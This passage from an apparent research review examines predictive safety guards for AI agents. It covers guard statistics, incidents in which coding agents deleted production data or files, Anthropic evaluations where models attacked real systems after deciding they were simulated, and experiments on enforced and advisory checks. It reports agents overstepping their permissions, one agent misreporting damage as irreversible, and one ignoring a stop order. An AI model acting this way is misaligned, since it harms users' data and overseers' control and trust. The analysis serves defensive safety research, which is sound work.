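### How errors build up

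A prediction several steps ahead depends on the predictions before it. If each prediction has a probability p of being right and the errors are independent, then:

chance that all n predictions are right = pⁿ

If a world model predicts each step with 95% accuracy, its chance of predicting ten steps correctly is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For 20 steps, the chance is about 36%. To have a 95% chance of predicting all ten steps correctly, the model would need an accuracy of about 99.5% per step.

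Errors are rarely independent. One wrong assumption, such as that the mailbox has a backup, can make every prediction that depends on it wrong. An early mistake can also cause new ones later in the rollout. For the same average accuracy, errors that occur together leave more rollouts completely correct but put more errors in the rest.

Some prediction errors don't affect the result. For example, an agent can still buy the right product if the world model wrongly describes one it never buys. Li and colleagues had agents complete tasks inside the trained world model, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. The replayed actions succeeded 96% as often as agents that had worked in the real environment from the start for household tasks, and 67% as often in the online shop. The shop result is better than the per-step accuracy of 79.1% might suggest, since independent errors at that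 rate would leave only about 31% of five-step rollouts completely correct.

Real observations can stop errors from building up. In the online shop, the world model had trouble generating realistic search results. When Li and colleagues started the simulation with real search results, the figure for a GPT-4o agent rose from 56% to nearly 100%. A guard that predicts one action at a time has a similar advantage, because it receives the real result before making its next prediction, but it can't foresee a problem several steps ahead.

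### Why high accuracy can mislead

Accuracy can also be a poor measure of a guard when harmful actions are rare. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. A guard has a recall of 60% and a false alarm rate of 4.5%, the rate that Chen and colleagues measured for SafePred on individual actions. The recall is an assumption for this example. The guard then produces:

- harmful actions caught: 0.60 × 100 = 60
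- harmful actions missed: 100 − 60 = 40
- false alarms: 0.045 × 9,900 = 445.5, or about 446

The guard classifies 9,514 of the 10,000 actions correctly, so its accuracy is 95.1%. A guard that never flagged an action would have a higher accuracy, 99%, because it would be right about all 9,900 harmless actions, but it would miss all 100 harmful ones.

The 60% guard also raises about 506 alarms, of which only 60, or 12%, are correct. That share depends heavily on how common harmful actions are, even if the guard itself doesn't change. If b is the share of actions that are harmful, r is the recall and f is the false alarm rate, then:

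share of alarms that are correct = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

| Harmful actions out of 10,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 225 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 405 | 60% |
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 446 | 12% |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 450 | 1% |

Many tests of guards use about as many harmful cases as harmless ones, as in the first row, and in such a test nearly every alarm would be correct. If the same guard monitored an agent that caused harm once in 1,000 actions, about 75 of every 76 alarms would be false.

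Whether this is acceptable depends on how much work the alarms create and how much harm they prevent. Checking all 506 alarms for two minutes each would take a person about 17 hours. That would be worthwhile if one of the 60 harmful actions deleted the lease, but probably not if all 60 only misfiled newsletters. The calculation also assumes that the person checks the last alarm as carefully as the first, even after finding that seven out of every eight were false.

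## What goes wrong when the agent's picture of the world is false?

A predictor can reason correctly and still approve a disastrous action if some of its information is wrong. For example, the clean-up script that would have deleted a computer's system programs was safe on any machine with the workspace variable set. In several accidents in 2025 and 2026, an agent similarly took a step that would have been reasonable if its assumptions had been true.

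A false belief here is an untrue assumption that an agent acts on or writes down. Most of the evidence comes from people who lost data or from companies involved. Nobody has counted the tasks in which a similar mistake did no damage, so the cases can show how false beliefs lead to harm but not how often they do.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was Cursor, a widely used programming tool, running the language model Claude Opus 4.6. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* notes that both were well-regarded products, which makes it harder to blame the accident on a poor choice of tool.

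The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate version of the system for trying out changes. It ran into a problem with login credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a volume (a unit of storage, like a disk) at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems.

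To do this, the agent needed a token, a kind of password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it also allowed volumes to be deleted. The agent sent Railway a single request containing the volume's ID, and Railway's system deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup, then spent the day helping the firms rebuild recent bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

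In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab agrees that nobody had told the agent to delete a database, but he differs from Crane on the backups. Crane wrote that Railway stored the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they disappeared with it. Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, even for customers who haven't set up backups. He adds that the agent's request made the customer's backups look unavailable on screen. Crane therefore had no recent backup that he could see or use, but Railway could still recover the data.

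Reports also conflict on whether the data was recovered. When Crane published his account, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. Techzine's report that data from the past few months could not be fully recovered matches that stage. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab also says the customer has all its data back. PocketOS therefore seems to have lost access to its recent data for about three days, not permanently. But it couldn't undo the deletion without Railway's help, and the rental firms had already worked through a weekend without their records.

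This recovery doesn't mean Railway can reverse every deletion. In a thread on Railway's forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer asked for similar help after a command deleted data from inside a database. Someone replied that this case was very different from PocketOS's. Railway had a snapshot for PocketOS because the agent had deleted the whole volume through Railway's system.

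The accounts differ on the token too. Crane complained that every Railway token had full power over an account. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, including ones limited to a single project or environment, but concedes that Railway's process didn't make the right choice obvious. They agree that this token could do much more than its purpose required. Each had a reason to blame someone or something else, so the points they agree on are the most reliable.

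### What the agent's explanation is worth

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would be "scoped to staging only". It said it hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume or read Railway's documentation. This explanation is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, although news reports called it a confession.

A language model writes such an explanation from the conversation so far, which in this case included the deletion and a request to account for it. The explanation can be plausible whether or not it matches the process that produced the command. Parts of it are easy to check, since a complete log would show whether the agent had looked up the volume or opened the documentation. But the log could confirm that the agent had made the guess about staging only if the agent had written it down beforehand, and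 Crane's post contains no reasoning from before the deletion.

The explanation also doesn't make clear what the agent falsely believed. The agent may have mistaken a production volume for a staging one, or the two environments may have shared a volume. Abdelwahab says the request deleted a production volume but doesn't say how the agent chose it.

An earlier accident shows that an agent can misreport the damage it has done. In July 2025, an agent made by the company Replit deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor. It then told him that it had destroyed every version and that he couldn't restore the data. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse* reports that Lemkin tried the restore function anyway and it worked. He told Fortune (2025) that he would have challenged the agent's claim if he had known what he had since learned. Lemkin could check the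 claim by trying to restore the database, but Crane had no similar way to test a statement about an agent's earlier reasoning.

### Could foresight have saved the database?

The agent's command specified the ID of the volume to delete but not the environment it belonged to. Any competent guard could have predicted that the volume would disappear. The guard would also have needed to know what was on the volume to predict that car rental firms would lose their bookings. A guard that assumed the volume belonged to staging would have predicted a minor loss.

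A guard could also have been wrong about whether anyone could undo the deletion. At the time, a customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to cancel the deletion. A request sent by a program, like the agent's, took effect immediately. A world model that had learned about Railway from descriptions of the website could reasonably have predicted that the deletion was reversible. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to requests from programs.

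A read-only check, which looks something up without changing it, would have had a better chance of revealing the error. If the agent had looked up which Railway services and environments were using the volume, it would probably have found it before sending its request.

A guard could also have blocked the deletion because nobody had asked for it, without predicting its consequences. In its explanation, the agent quotes a rule against destructive commands that the user hasn't requested, but the rule names only Git commands, so a guard that applied it literally would have allowed the deletion.

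### Assuming that a command worked

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at Cyware, lost files while trying out Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal. AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI* dates the report to 21 July. Gupta had asked the agent to move the contents of a folder into a new one. The agent issued commands to create the new folder and move the files there, and treated them all as successful. Afterwards it couldn't find the files. It told Gupta that the command to create the folder had probably failed and that it had misread the results of the moves.

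Gupta thought that, because the new folder didn't exist, Windows had renamed each file to the folder's name, so that each file overwrote the one before. But he wrote this analysis with the help of AI and said he knew almost nothing about how the Windows command worked. In a Hacker News discussion reproduced by frontpage, one reader objected that Windows refuses to move several files onto a single name. Another pointed out that overwriting would have left one file with that name, which the output didn't show. A third suggested that the files might have moved correctly and the agent then looked in the wrong place.

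The cause is still unsettled, but the agent clearly had a wrong idea of where the files were. A world model might well have predicted that both steps would succeed, since the terminal models that Imgrund and colleagues tested missed about half or more of all failures. Listing the new folder before moving anything would have shown whether it existed. If it did, the agent could have moved one file and looked for it before moving the rest, which would have limited the loss to one file, whatever the cause.

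### A test copy connected to live files

In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 of his working files. He had asked it to repair software for analysing stock-option data and told it to work only on copies. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that ten of the 11 repair jobs went smoothly. The last involved replacing an old test copy with a new one.

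The old copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the computer, in this case to the live files. When the agent cleared out the test copy, the deletion followed the junctions and removed the originals. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, this took 103 seconds. The agent had written the clean-up script and included a safeguard against such links, but the safeguard covered only the top level of folders.

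The deletion also destroyed the stored contents in the project's Git history. Git could still list thousands of file names but couldn't restore the files. The account depends on one Reddit post that no longer exists, so it is much less certain than the PocketOS case, where both companies confirmed the deletion.

The agent assumed that everything below the test folder belonged to the test. A language model asked to predict the deletion's effects would probably make the same assumption, because it would see only paths that began with the test folder's name. A read-only search for junctions at every level would have found all 614. The clean-up should have removed about 7,300 files, but it removed about 55,550. Counting the files first might also have revealed the problem, but only if the count followed junctions in the same way as the deletion did.

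An agent can also have a false belief about its command instead of the folder. *[Windows] Agent Shell*, an unconfirmed user report on Cursor's forum, describes an agent that tried to delete one temporary folder. The path in its command ended with a backslash just before the closing quotation mark, which Windows interpreted differently than the agent intended. The deletion spread to the whole drive, with about 210,000 deletions recorded in 40 seconds. The agent then saw that the temporary folder was still there and concluded that the clean-up had failed, although the error messages already listed folders from all over the drive. Running a command that only lists files on the same path first would probably have revealed the problem.

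A read-only check also has to read from the right source. Fortune (2026) reports that a user named Grigorev asked Claude Code to clean up duplicates. A setup mistake on his new laptop caused the automation to misidentify which parts of the system were real and which were safe to delete, and it erased the production system. Support staff at Amazon's cloud service helped him restore the data. The plan would have looked correct if the agent had checked it against the laptop's faulty setup, so the agent needed to check it against the running system.

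### Real systems taken for a simulation

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the best-documented example of a false belief. In these evaluations, a model has to break into computers set up for the exercise and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. But they did have access, because Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the test environments, had misunderstood each other.

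Anthropic checked 141,006 runs and found six in which models had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations. At first the models mistook these systems for part of the exercise. The three models involved then reacted differently to signs that the systems were real.

Claude Opus 4.7 carried out four of the runs, all against the same company, which had the same name as the fictional target. In all four, the model eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Correcting a false belief therefore isn't always enough to prevent an action, because the model can adopt a new false belief that leads to the same action.

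Claude Mythos 5 foresaw the harm of publishing a malicious program on a public site. Early in the run, it wrote that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because it didn't recognise the genuine organisations that vouched for the security of its connections. It also took the fact that the computers gave the year as 2026 as proof of a staged environment. It published the program, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. When automated scanners began to install the program, the model interpreted them as scripted characters in the exercise.

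The third, an internal research model, also broke into a real system. It later noticed that the computer belonged to an account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped. Anthropic notes that this was the newest of the three models, but that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

These accounts draw on reasoning the models wrote during the runs, so they are better evidence than explanations requested afterwards. That reasoning can still leave out things that influenced the models.

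In the Mythos run, the model correctly predicted what would happen if the internet were real, but wrongly concluded that it was simulated. A more detailed forecast of the program's effects would have made no difference, because the model would have assumed that all of those effects were simulated too.

A read-only check by the models would have been hard to interpret. Exercises of this kind often include realistic details, so a realistic website isn't strong evidence that the models are on the real internet. The people running the evaluations could have found out by testing for internet access before each run, which Anthropic lists among the precautions that could have prevented the incidents.

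Mistakes should have been harmless in PocketOS's staging environment, the developer's test copy and Anthropic's evaluations. An agent that believes its mistakes are harmless has a reason to take bigger risks, so if its environment isn't fully separated from real systems, it can do more damage than if it had known it was working on a real system.

People can also rely too much on a successful test. TechRadar describes how Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, tried an agent on a small practice inbox in February 2026. It worked as she intended, but when she gave it access to her real inbox, it began deleting and archiving hundreds of emails and didn't stop when she told it to.

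### Why a checker can repeat the agent's mistake

A guard that checks every action seems to offer protection against false beliefs, but it may hold the same ones. Suppose that 2% of an agent's destructive actions rest on a false belief, and that a checker with independent information misses 10% of these. The share of all destructive actions that rest on a false belief and still get through is:

0.02 × 0.10 = 0.2%

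Now suppose that the checker shares the agent's false belief in 70% of these cases and approves all of them. In the other 30%, it still misses 10%:

0.02 × (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.10) = 1.46%

More than seven times as many bad actions get through. If e is the share of actions that rest on a false belief, s is the share of those beliefs that the checker also holds, and m is the share it misses otherwise, then:

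share that gets through = e × (s + (1 − s) × m)

The table applies this formula to 10,000 destructive actions, of which 200 rest on a false belief.

| Beliefs the checker shares (s) | Other cases it misses (m) | Bad actions that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 20 |
| 70% | 10% | 146 |
| 70% | 1% | 141 |
| 35% | 10% | 83 |

When the checker shares 70% of the agent's false beliefs, making it ten times better at everything else stops only about five more bad actions, while halving the number of shared false beliefs stops 63 more. Adding a second checker with the same false beliefs as the first also stops only about five more, even if its other mistakes are independent.

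These percentages are assumptions for the example, and the real value of s is hard to determine. Tests of guards often supply a record of the agent's past actions and a label marking the next action as harmful or not. If the record is accurate, the test mostly measures m. In the example, a guard that missed 10% of harmful actions in such a test would miss 73% of the harmful actions that rest on false beliefs.

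A checker can pick up the agent's beliefs in several ways. It may read the same instructions and history, or use the same language model. It may also read the agent's reasons for the action, as SafePred does. In the mailbox example, the agent might note that the archive contains copies of all signed documents. If the checker reads this note before judging the deletion of old messages, it has no reason to object, even though the archive has no copy of the lease.

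A checker's independence depends on where it gets its facts as well as on which model it uses. Using a different language model helps if the agent has misread something that the other model would read correctly, but it helps much less if the information itself is false. In Anthropic's evaluations, a checker from any company would have read that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. But a checker based on the same model as the agent could discover the missing lease by searching the archive.

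### Why the safest-looking plan can be riskier than it looks

Choosing the plan with the lowest predicted risk can also make an agent underestimate that plan's risk, even if its predictions are right on average. Suppose an agent has ten plans, each with a true risk of 2%, and the predictor independently rates each one at either 0.5% or 3.5%, with equal chance. The estimates average 2%, so the predictor isn't biased. But at least one plan will almost always be rated 0.5%, and the agent will choose a plan that is four times as risky as predicted.

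But the agent doesn't choose an average plan. It chooses one that the predictor has rated at 0.5%, if there is one, and the chance that at least one of the ten has this rating is:

1 − 0.5¹⁰ = 99.9%

The agent therefore almost always picks a plan that looks four times safer than it is. Over 1,000 such choices, it would expect about five accidents but have about 20. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. The table shows how the gap grows with the number of plans.

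| Plans compared | Chance that at least one is rated 0.5% | Average predicted risk of the chosen plan | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 0.9% | 2% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 0.6% | 2% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.5% | 2% |

The same thing can happen when an agent proposes one plan at a time and a guard sends back those it rejects. If the guard's limit is 1%, it should reject every plan in this example. But the guard has a 50% chance of rating each new plan at 0.5%, so an agent with three attempts has an 87.5% chance of getting one approved. Revision makes an action safer only if the new plan is better, and a guard with noisy estimates may approve one that isn't.

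Choosing the plan with the lowest estimate can still be sensible when the plans differ. Suppose five plans have a true risk of 1% and five have a true risk of 3%, and for each plan the predictor is equally likely to give half or one and a half times the true figure. The lowest estimate will be 0.5% about 97% of the time, and only the safer plans can receive that estimate. The agent then takes a 1% risk, compared with an average of 2% if it chose at random. But the true risk is twice the estimate, which matters if the agent uses the estimate to decide whether to act at all.

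This effect depends on the predictor making different errors about different plans. If its estimates for all ten plans rely on the same false belief, such as that the lease has a second copy, they will tend to be wrong in the same direction. Comparing the plans then adds little overconfidence, but it doesn't expose the mistake either, because every plan that deletes the lease looks safe.

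## Do predictive guards make agents safer?

Developers of predictive guards usually compare a guarded agent with an unguarded one. If the guarded agent does better, the predictions may have helped, or any check that blocked some actions might have done as well. Zhao and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by varying how much influence a prediction had over the agent, and then tampering with the predictions.

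The experiment compared three conditions. With no prediction, the agent relied on its own reasoning. With optional advice, the agent could use a tool to send a proposed action to a world model and get a forecast of the action's risks, but it could ignore the forecast or never use the tool. With an enforced check, a guard modelled on SafePred automatically examined proposed actions and blocked any whose predicted risk was too high. The guard then returned the forecast so that the agent could revise the action, up to a limited number of attempts. In the main comparison, the same language model served as both agent and predictor.

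Suppose the mailbox agent is about to forward the staff complaint to the contractor. With optional advice, it might ask for a forecast, read a warning and forward the complaint anyway. An enforced check would stop it unless the world model rated the risk as acceptable.

### Two environments, two kinds of harm

The digital tasks come from HarnessAudit, which Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) present in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*. HarnessAudit has 210 tasks in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and office work. The requests are harmless, but the agent can reach tools and records it has no permission to use. In an average task, about half the entries in the permission list mark a tool as forbidden.

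Zhao and colleagues report three scores for these tasks, each from 0 to 100. Safety adherence falls when the agent uses the wrong tool, opens the wrong record or passes information to the wrong party. Action validity measures whether the agent's tool use suited the task. Completion measures how much of the task the agent finished.

The household tasks come from *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which has 161 scenarios and 388 hazards in a physics simulator. For example, an agent that has to put an apple on a plate may open the cabinet and find the plate stained, so it must clean the plate first. The main measure is confirmed safe success, the share of runs in which the checks confirm that the agent finished the task and met every safety condition on the way.

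### Results on digital tasks

The table gives safety adherence and completion for four agents in the three conditions.

| Agent | Adherence, no prediction | Adherence, advice | Adherence, enforced | Completion, no prediction | Completion, advice | Completion, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
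| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

The enforced check raised safety adherence for all four agents, by 2.7 to 10.1 points, while advice lowered it for two. Zhao and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but they measured the unguarded Qwen agent three times, as the baseline for three predictors. Its adherence was 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8, so a difference of about two points could be chance. The enforced check's gains are well above that for Qwen, GLM and GPT-5.6-Terra, but not for Gemini.

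Using a separate model to make the predictions didn't make the enforced check more effective. The check raised Qwen's adherence by 8.3 points when Qwen made the predictions, but by only 2.7 points with Gemini-3.7-Flash and 3.7 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Advice lowered Qwen's adherence with all three predictors, by 3.4 to 5.9 points, which is harder to dismiss as chance.

The enforced check also reduced completion for three of the four agents, most of all for GLM. An agent that does less has fewer chances to break a rule, so adherence can rise simply because less work got done. HarnessAudit's overall score accounts for this by multiplying adherence by a score that consists mostly of completion. A rough version of that score, the product of the two averages in the table divided by 100, rises under the enforced check for all four agents, by between 1.5 and 5.9 points, so on this measure the gain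 in adherence outweighed any loss in completion. Advice lowered it for three agents.

The gain required much more computation. The enforced check raised average use per task from about 135,000 tokens to 850,000, 6.3 times as many. Optional advice raised it to 288,000, roughly double the amount used without either.

### Results on household tasks

| Agent | Safe success, no prediction | Safe success, advice | Safe success, enforced | Task success, no prediction | Task success, enforced |
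|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% | 77.6% | 77.6% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 20.4% | 20.0% | 33.0% | 96.2% | 92.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 28.3% | 28.9% | 21.2% | 98.7% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.5% | 22.0% | 26.0% | 97.5% | 94.0% |

In the household tasks, the enforced check raised confirmed safe success for Gemini and lowered it for the other three agents. Token use rose from about 45,000 to 141,000 per task.

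Most of these differences are too small to interpret. Qwen's percentages are consistent with 37 safe successes out of 161 without prediction and 36 with the enforced check. In the household tasks, GPT-5.6-Terra's safe success rate was 5.5 points lower with optional advice than without the tool, but it never called the prediction tool, so no forecast can have caused the drop. Only GLM's fall and Gemini's rise under the enforced check are larger than this drop.

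Gemini's rise may be due to missing runs. Zhao and colleagues don't state how many runs each percentage is based on, but the figures fit 32 safe successes in 157 runs without prediction and 31 in 94 runs with the enforced check. If those counts are right, 63 runs are missing from the guarded condition. If none of them had been a safe success, the guarded rate would be 31 out of 157, or 19.7%, slightly below the unguarded rate. The true guarded rate is probably between 19.7% and the reported figure, but how much Gemini improved depends on why those runs are missing.

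A guard may help less in a kitchen than in an office because it examines the actions an agent proposes and can miss the ones the agent forgets. In about three-quarters of *IS-Bench*'s hazards, the agent has to do something after a risky step, such as turning off the stove when it has finished cooking. If it forgets, there may be no dangerous action for the guard to block. A mailbox agent could make the same kind of mistake by turning on an automatic reply and never turning it off.

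Lu and colleagues also found that agents failed mainly because they didn't notice hazards. A predictor built on the same model would probably miss many of the same hazards.

One household run shows how an enforced check can fail even after it detects the danger. The agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The guard blocked the action and advised switching off the strip. The agent tried, but the simulator didn't allow it. When the agent proposed pouring again, the world model rated the risk at 0.45, below the limit of 0.7, although the strip was still live. The guard let the action through, and the run failed both its safety check and its task check.

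### Do agents use the predictions they get?

Optional advice can help only if the agent asks for it and draws the right conclusion. Agents consulted the world model in 25% to 47% of runs in the digital tasks and 0% to 16% in the household tasks. After a consultation in the digital tasks, agents changed their next proposal about nine times out of ten. But unsafe actions became safe at a recorded rate of between 0% and 20%, so most of these changes did not improve safety.

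Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents sometimes treat a forecast as reassurance. In one run, an agent drafted a compliance report and then consulted the world model, reasoning that filing was irreversible and the check took little effort. The world model predicted no violations and the agent filed the report unchanged, but the benchmark recorded a breach of a rule about access to a neighbouring case. Agents could also foresee some risks without an external prediction. One switched off an electric fan before cleaning it. These are a few selected runs, so they can't show how often agents are falsely reassured or foresee risks on their own.

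An agent might be right to ignore a predictor that is often wrong. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had an accurate one. Nine models attempted four kinds of simulated task: crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, finding a place in a building, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving a box-pushing puzzle. Before acting, an agent could try its moves in an exact copy of the environment.

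The nine models' average success rate was 36.6% without the simulator, 33.4% when agents could choose to use it, and 21.6% when their instructions required it. Optional access raised overall success for only two models, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, by one or two percentage points.

Qian and colleagues report that some agents used simulation in fewer than 1% of cases on a separate set of questions about pictures. In the four tasks above, use ranged from 7% of runs for the smallest Qwen model to almost 100% for Llama-4-Maverick, with GPT-5 at 21%. Low use explains only part of the poor result, since Llama-4-Maverick used the simulator in almost every run and its success rate still fell from 35% to 27%.

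Agents' misuse of the simulator explains more of the failures. Some agents kept planning and simulating without making progress, and others misinterpreted the simulator's results. Agents also tended to test a single plan instead of comparing several. In the picture questions, a video model generated the predictions, and asking it about one wrong guess could produce a scene that seemed to confirm the guess.

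Another, simpler explanation for the steep fall in success under compulsory simulation is that each simulation used up one of the 15 turns allowed per run. GPT-4o-mini used an average of about 12 turns on simulation, and its success rate fell from 27% to 4%. GPT-5 used about four, and its success rate fell from 47% to 38%. A guard that checks actions from outside wouldn't use up the agent's turns, so these results are weak evidence about enforced checks.

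Of these tasks, the frozen lake comes closest to testing irreversible actions, because falling into a hole ends the run. GPT-5's success rate on it rose from 77% to 89% with optional simulation and to 91% with compulsory simulation. That is only about eight or nine more successes in 64 games, and most other models didn't improve. Still, it suggests that a capable agent can benefit from looking ahead when a mistake can't be undone.

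### How risk recall changes with the horizon

An enforced check depends less on the agent's judgement and more on the predictor's. Zhao and colleagues tested seven models as predictors on recorded runs, looking up to six actions ahead in the digital tasks and three in the household tasks. Each model had to predict whether a particular future action would be risky and which rules it would break.

Several models had much lower recall of risky actions beyond the first horizon. In some cases their overall accuracy still stayed fairly steady, which can happen when most actions are harmless. Zhao and colleagues plot these results as curves but don't give the exact values. Some household curves recovered at later horizons, and Qwen-AgentWorld's recall stayed comparatively stable when it predicted the later risk directly.

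Neither direct prediction nor a rollout was consistently better. For Qwen3.5-27B at the sixth action, the rollout gave higher accuracy but lower recall.

The test labels one exact action, so the predictor must guess what the agent will do as well as whether it will be harmful. If it warns that the mailbox agent will delete the lease four steps later and the agent does so five steps later, the test counts a false alarm and a miss, even though a guard that gave that warning would still be useful. Predictors that received the task's full rules often identified more of the risks than those that received rules extracted from other tasks or general safety guidance.

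### Tampering with the forecast

If the content of a forecast makes an agent safer, damaging that content should remove the benefit. Zhao and colleagues kept the enforced check in the digital tasks and altered the world model's output in five ways. They deleted the explanation, replaced it with unrelated text, garbled its key words, replaced it with filler of similar length, or reversed the whole prediction so that risky actions appeared safe and safe ones risky. They also tested replacing the prediction with the result of running the action in a real sandbox.

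The table shows some of the results for Qwen3.5-27B. The last column is the rough product of adherence and completion.

| What the guard used | Safety adherence | Completion | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 76.8 | 83.6 | 64.2 |
| Ordinary prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 | 70.1 |
| Unrelated text | 88.6 | 71.9 | 63.7 |
| Reversed prediction | 90.1 | 13.7 | 12.3 |
| Real sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 | 66.3 |

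Compared with the ordinary forecast, unrelated text raised adherence by 3.5 points but lowered completion by 10.5 points. The reversed prediction gave the highest adherence, because an agent that can do very little has few chances to break a rule. The effect was even more extreme for Gemini, which scored a perfect 100 for adherence and 4.7 for completion with reversed predictions.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that safety gains can survive corrupted predictions, but their experiment shows this only for corrupted explanations. Four of the five alterations kept the world model's original judgement of whether the action was risky, so the guard could still block actions based on that judgement while giving the agent a useless explanation. Only the reversal changed the judgement, and it ruined the agent's work. Qwen therefore didn't need a meaningful explanation to score well on safety, but the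 experiment doesn't show that the guard could do without a prediction.

The explanation seems to have helped agents get work done. An agent that learns why the guard blocked its message can remove the confidential part and send the rest. If it gets an unrelated remark about folders instead, it has to guess or give up. With unrelated text, the product for Qwen was slightly lower than with no guard. These results fit those from *DreamGuard* and JANUS, where prediction also helped guards avoid interfering with harmless work.

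Deleting, replacing or garbling the explanation raised adherence and lowered completion for GLM, as it did for Qwen. The same changes lowered both adherence and completion for Gemini, so its safety did depend on what the forecast contained.

Compared with ordinary predictions, running the action in a real sandbox made little difference to the safety of two agents. Adherence went from 85.1 to 84.7 for Qwen and from 74.5 to 73.8 for GLM. But for Gemini, adherence rose from 72.2 to 82.4, and completion rose slightly, from 88.2 to 89.7. Better information can therefore help some agents a lot. All three still broke rules, partly because a sandbox run verifies one action, and the agent can still break a rule at a later step.

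### Blocking, revision or foresight?

An enforced check stops some actions, makes the agent reconsider, and supplies a forecast. To measure separately what the forecast adds, researchers would have to compare the check with a reactive guard that used the same model, rules and number of attempts. Zhao and colleagues didn't include such a guard.

Mohammadmirzaei built a reactive guard that gives a short reason when it blocks an action and allows two further proposals. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a guard that blocks unsafe actions and asks the agent to revise them without saying why, much like the condition in which Zhao and colleagues deleted the explanation. Revision may be fairly safe. In *RAIL Guard* (2026), agents revised their plans 31 times after safety feedback and never switched to a different unsafe tool call.

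HarnessAudit is also a poor test of foresight. Many of its violations involve using a forbidden tool or opening a record outside the task, and a guard that has the rules can often recognise these from the proposed action alone. The household tasks depend more on anticipating physical consequences, and the enforced check had no consistent benefit there. Much of the gain in digital work most likely came from checking rules and blocking violations, while the forecast mainly helped the agent find an acceptable alternative. This is an inference, because the comparison did not include a reactive guard.

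### Losing harmless work

Guards of other kinds also make agents safer partly by stopping useful work. In *AgentGuard* (2026), reviewers compared coding agents' runs with and without a guard. The guard prevented abnormal behaviour in 129 runs, and in 100 of these the agent still finished all the harmless work. But 55 runs lost some harmless work, and in seven the guard introduced new abnormal behaviour.

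*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) similarly found that guards that mainly block actions often stopped attacks by abandoning the user's task. With the paper's own guard, which chooses among three verdicts instead of two, agents completed more user tasks in every setting of the main attack benchmark, and the guard still stopped most attacks. Even a simple instruction can produce a trade-off between safety and task completion. When Lu and colleagues told household agents to identify hazards before planning, safety improved by an average of 9.3% and task success fell by 9.4%.

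A guard doesn't have to reduce task completion. In *RAIL Guard*'s experiment, the share of safe actions rose from 89.4% to 92.9% while completion stayed between 34% and 38%. But those agents failed most of their tasks even without the guard, so the experiment doesn't show how the guard would affect a more reliable agent.

A guard that predicts failures accurately can also make an agent perform worse. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* tested a language model that predicted when an agent was about to fail. The model scored 0.94 at ranking failures above successes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Letting it intervene cut one agent's performance by 26 percentage points and hardly affected another's. This may be because each false alarm interrupts a run that would have succeeded, and some agents recover from interruptions better than others.

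### Why developers report larger gains

Chen and colleagues reported that SafePred raised compliance on WASP by about 43 points and improved task success. Zhao and colleagues used a similar design but found that safety improved less and task completion often fell. Several differences between the studies could explain the different results.

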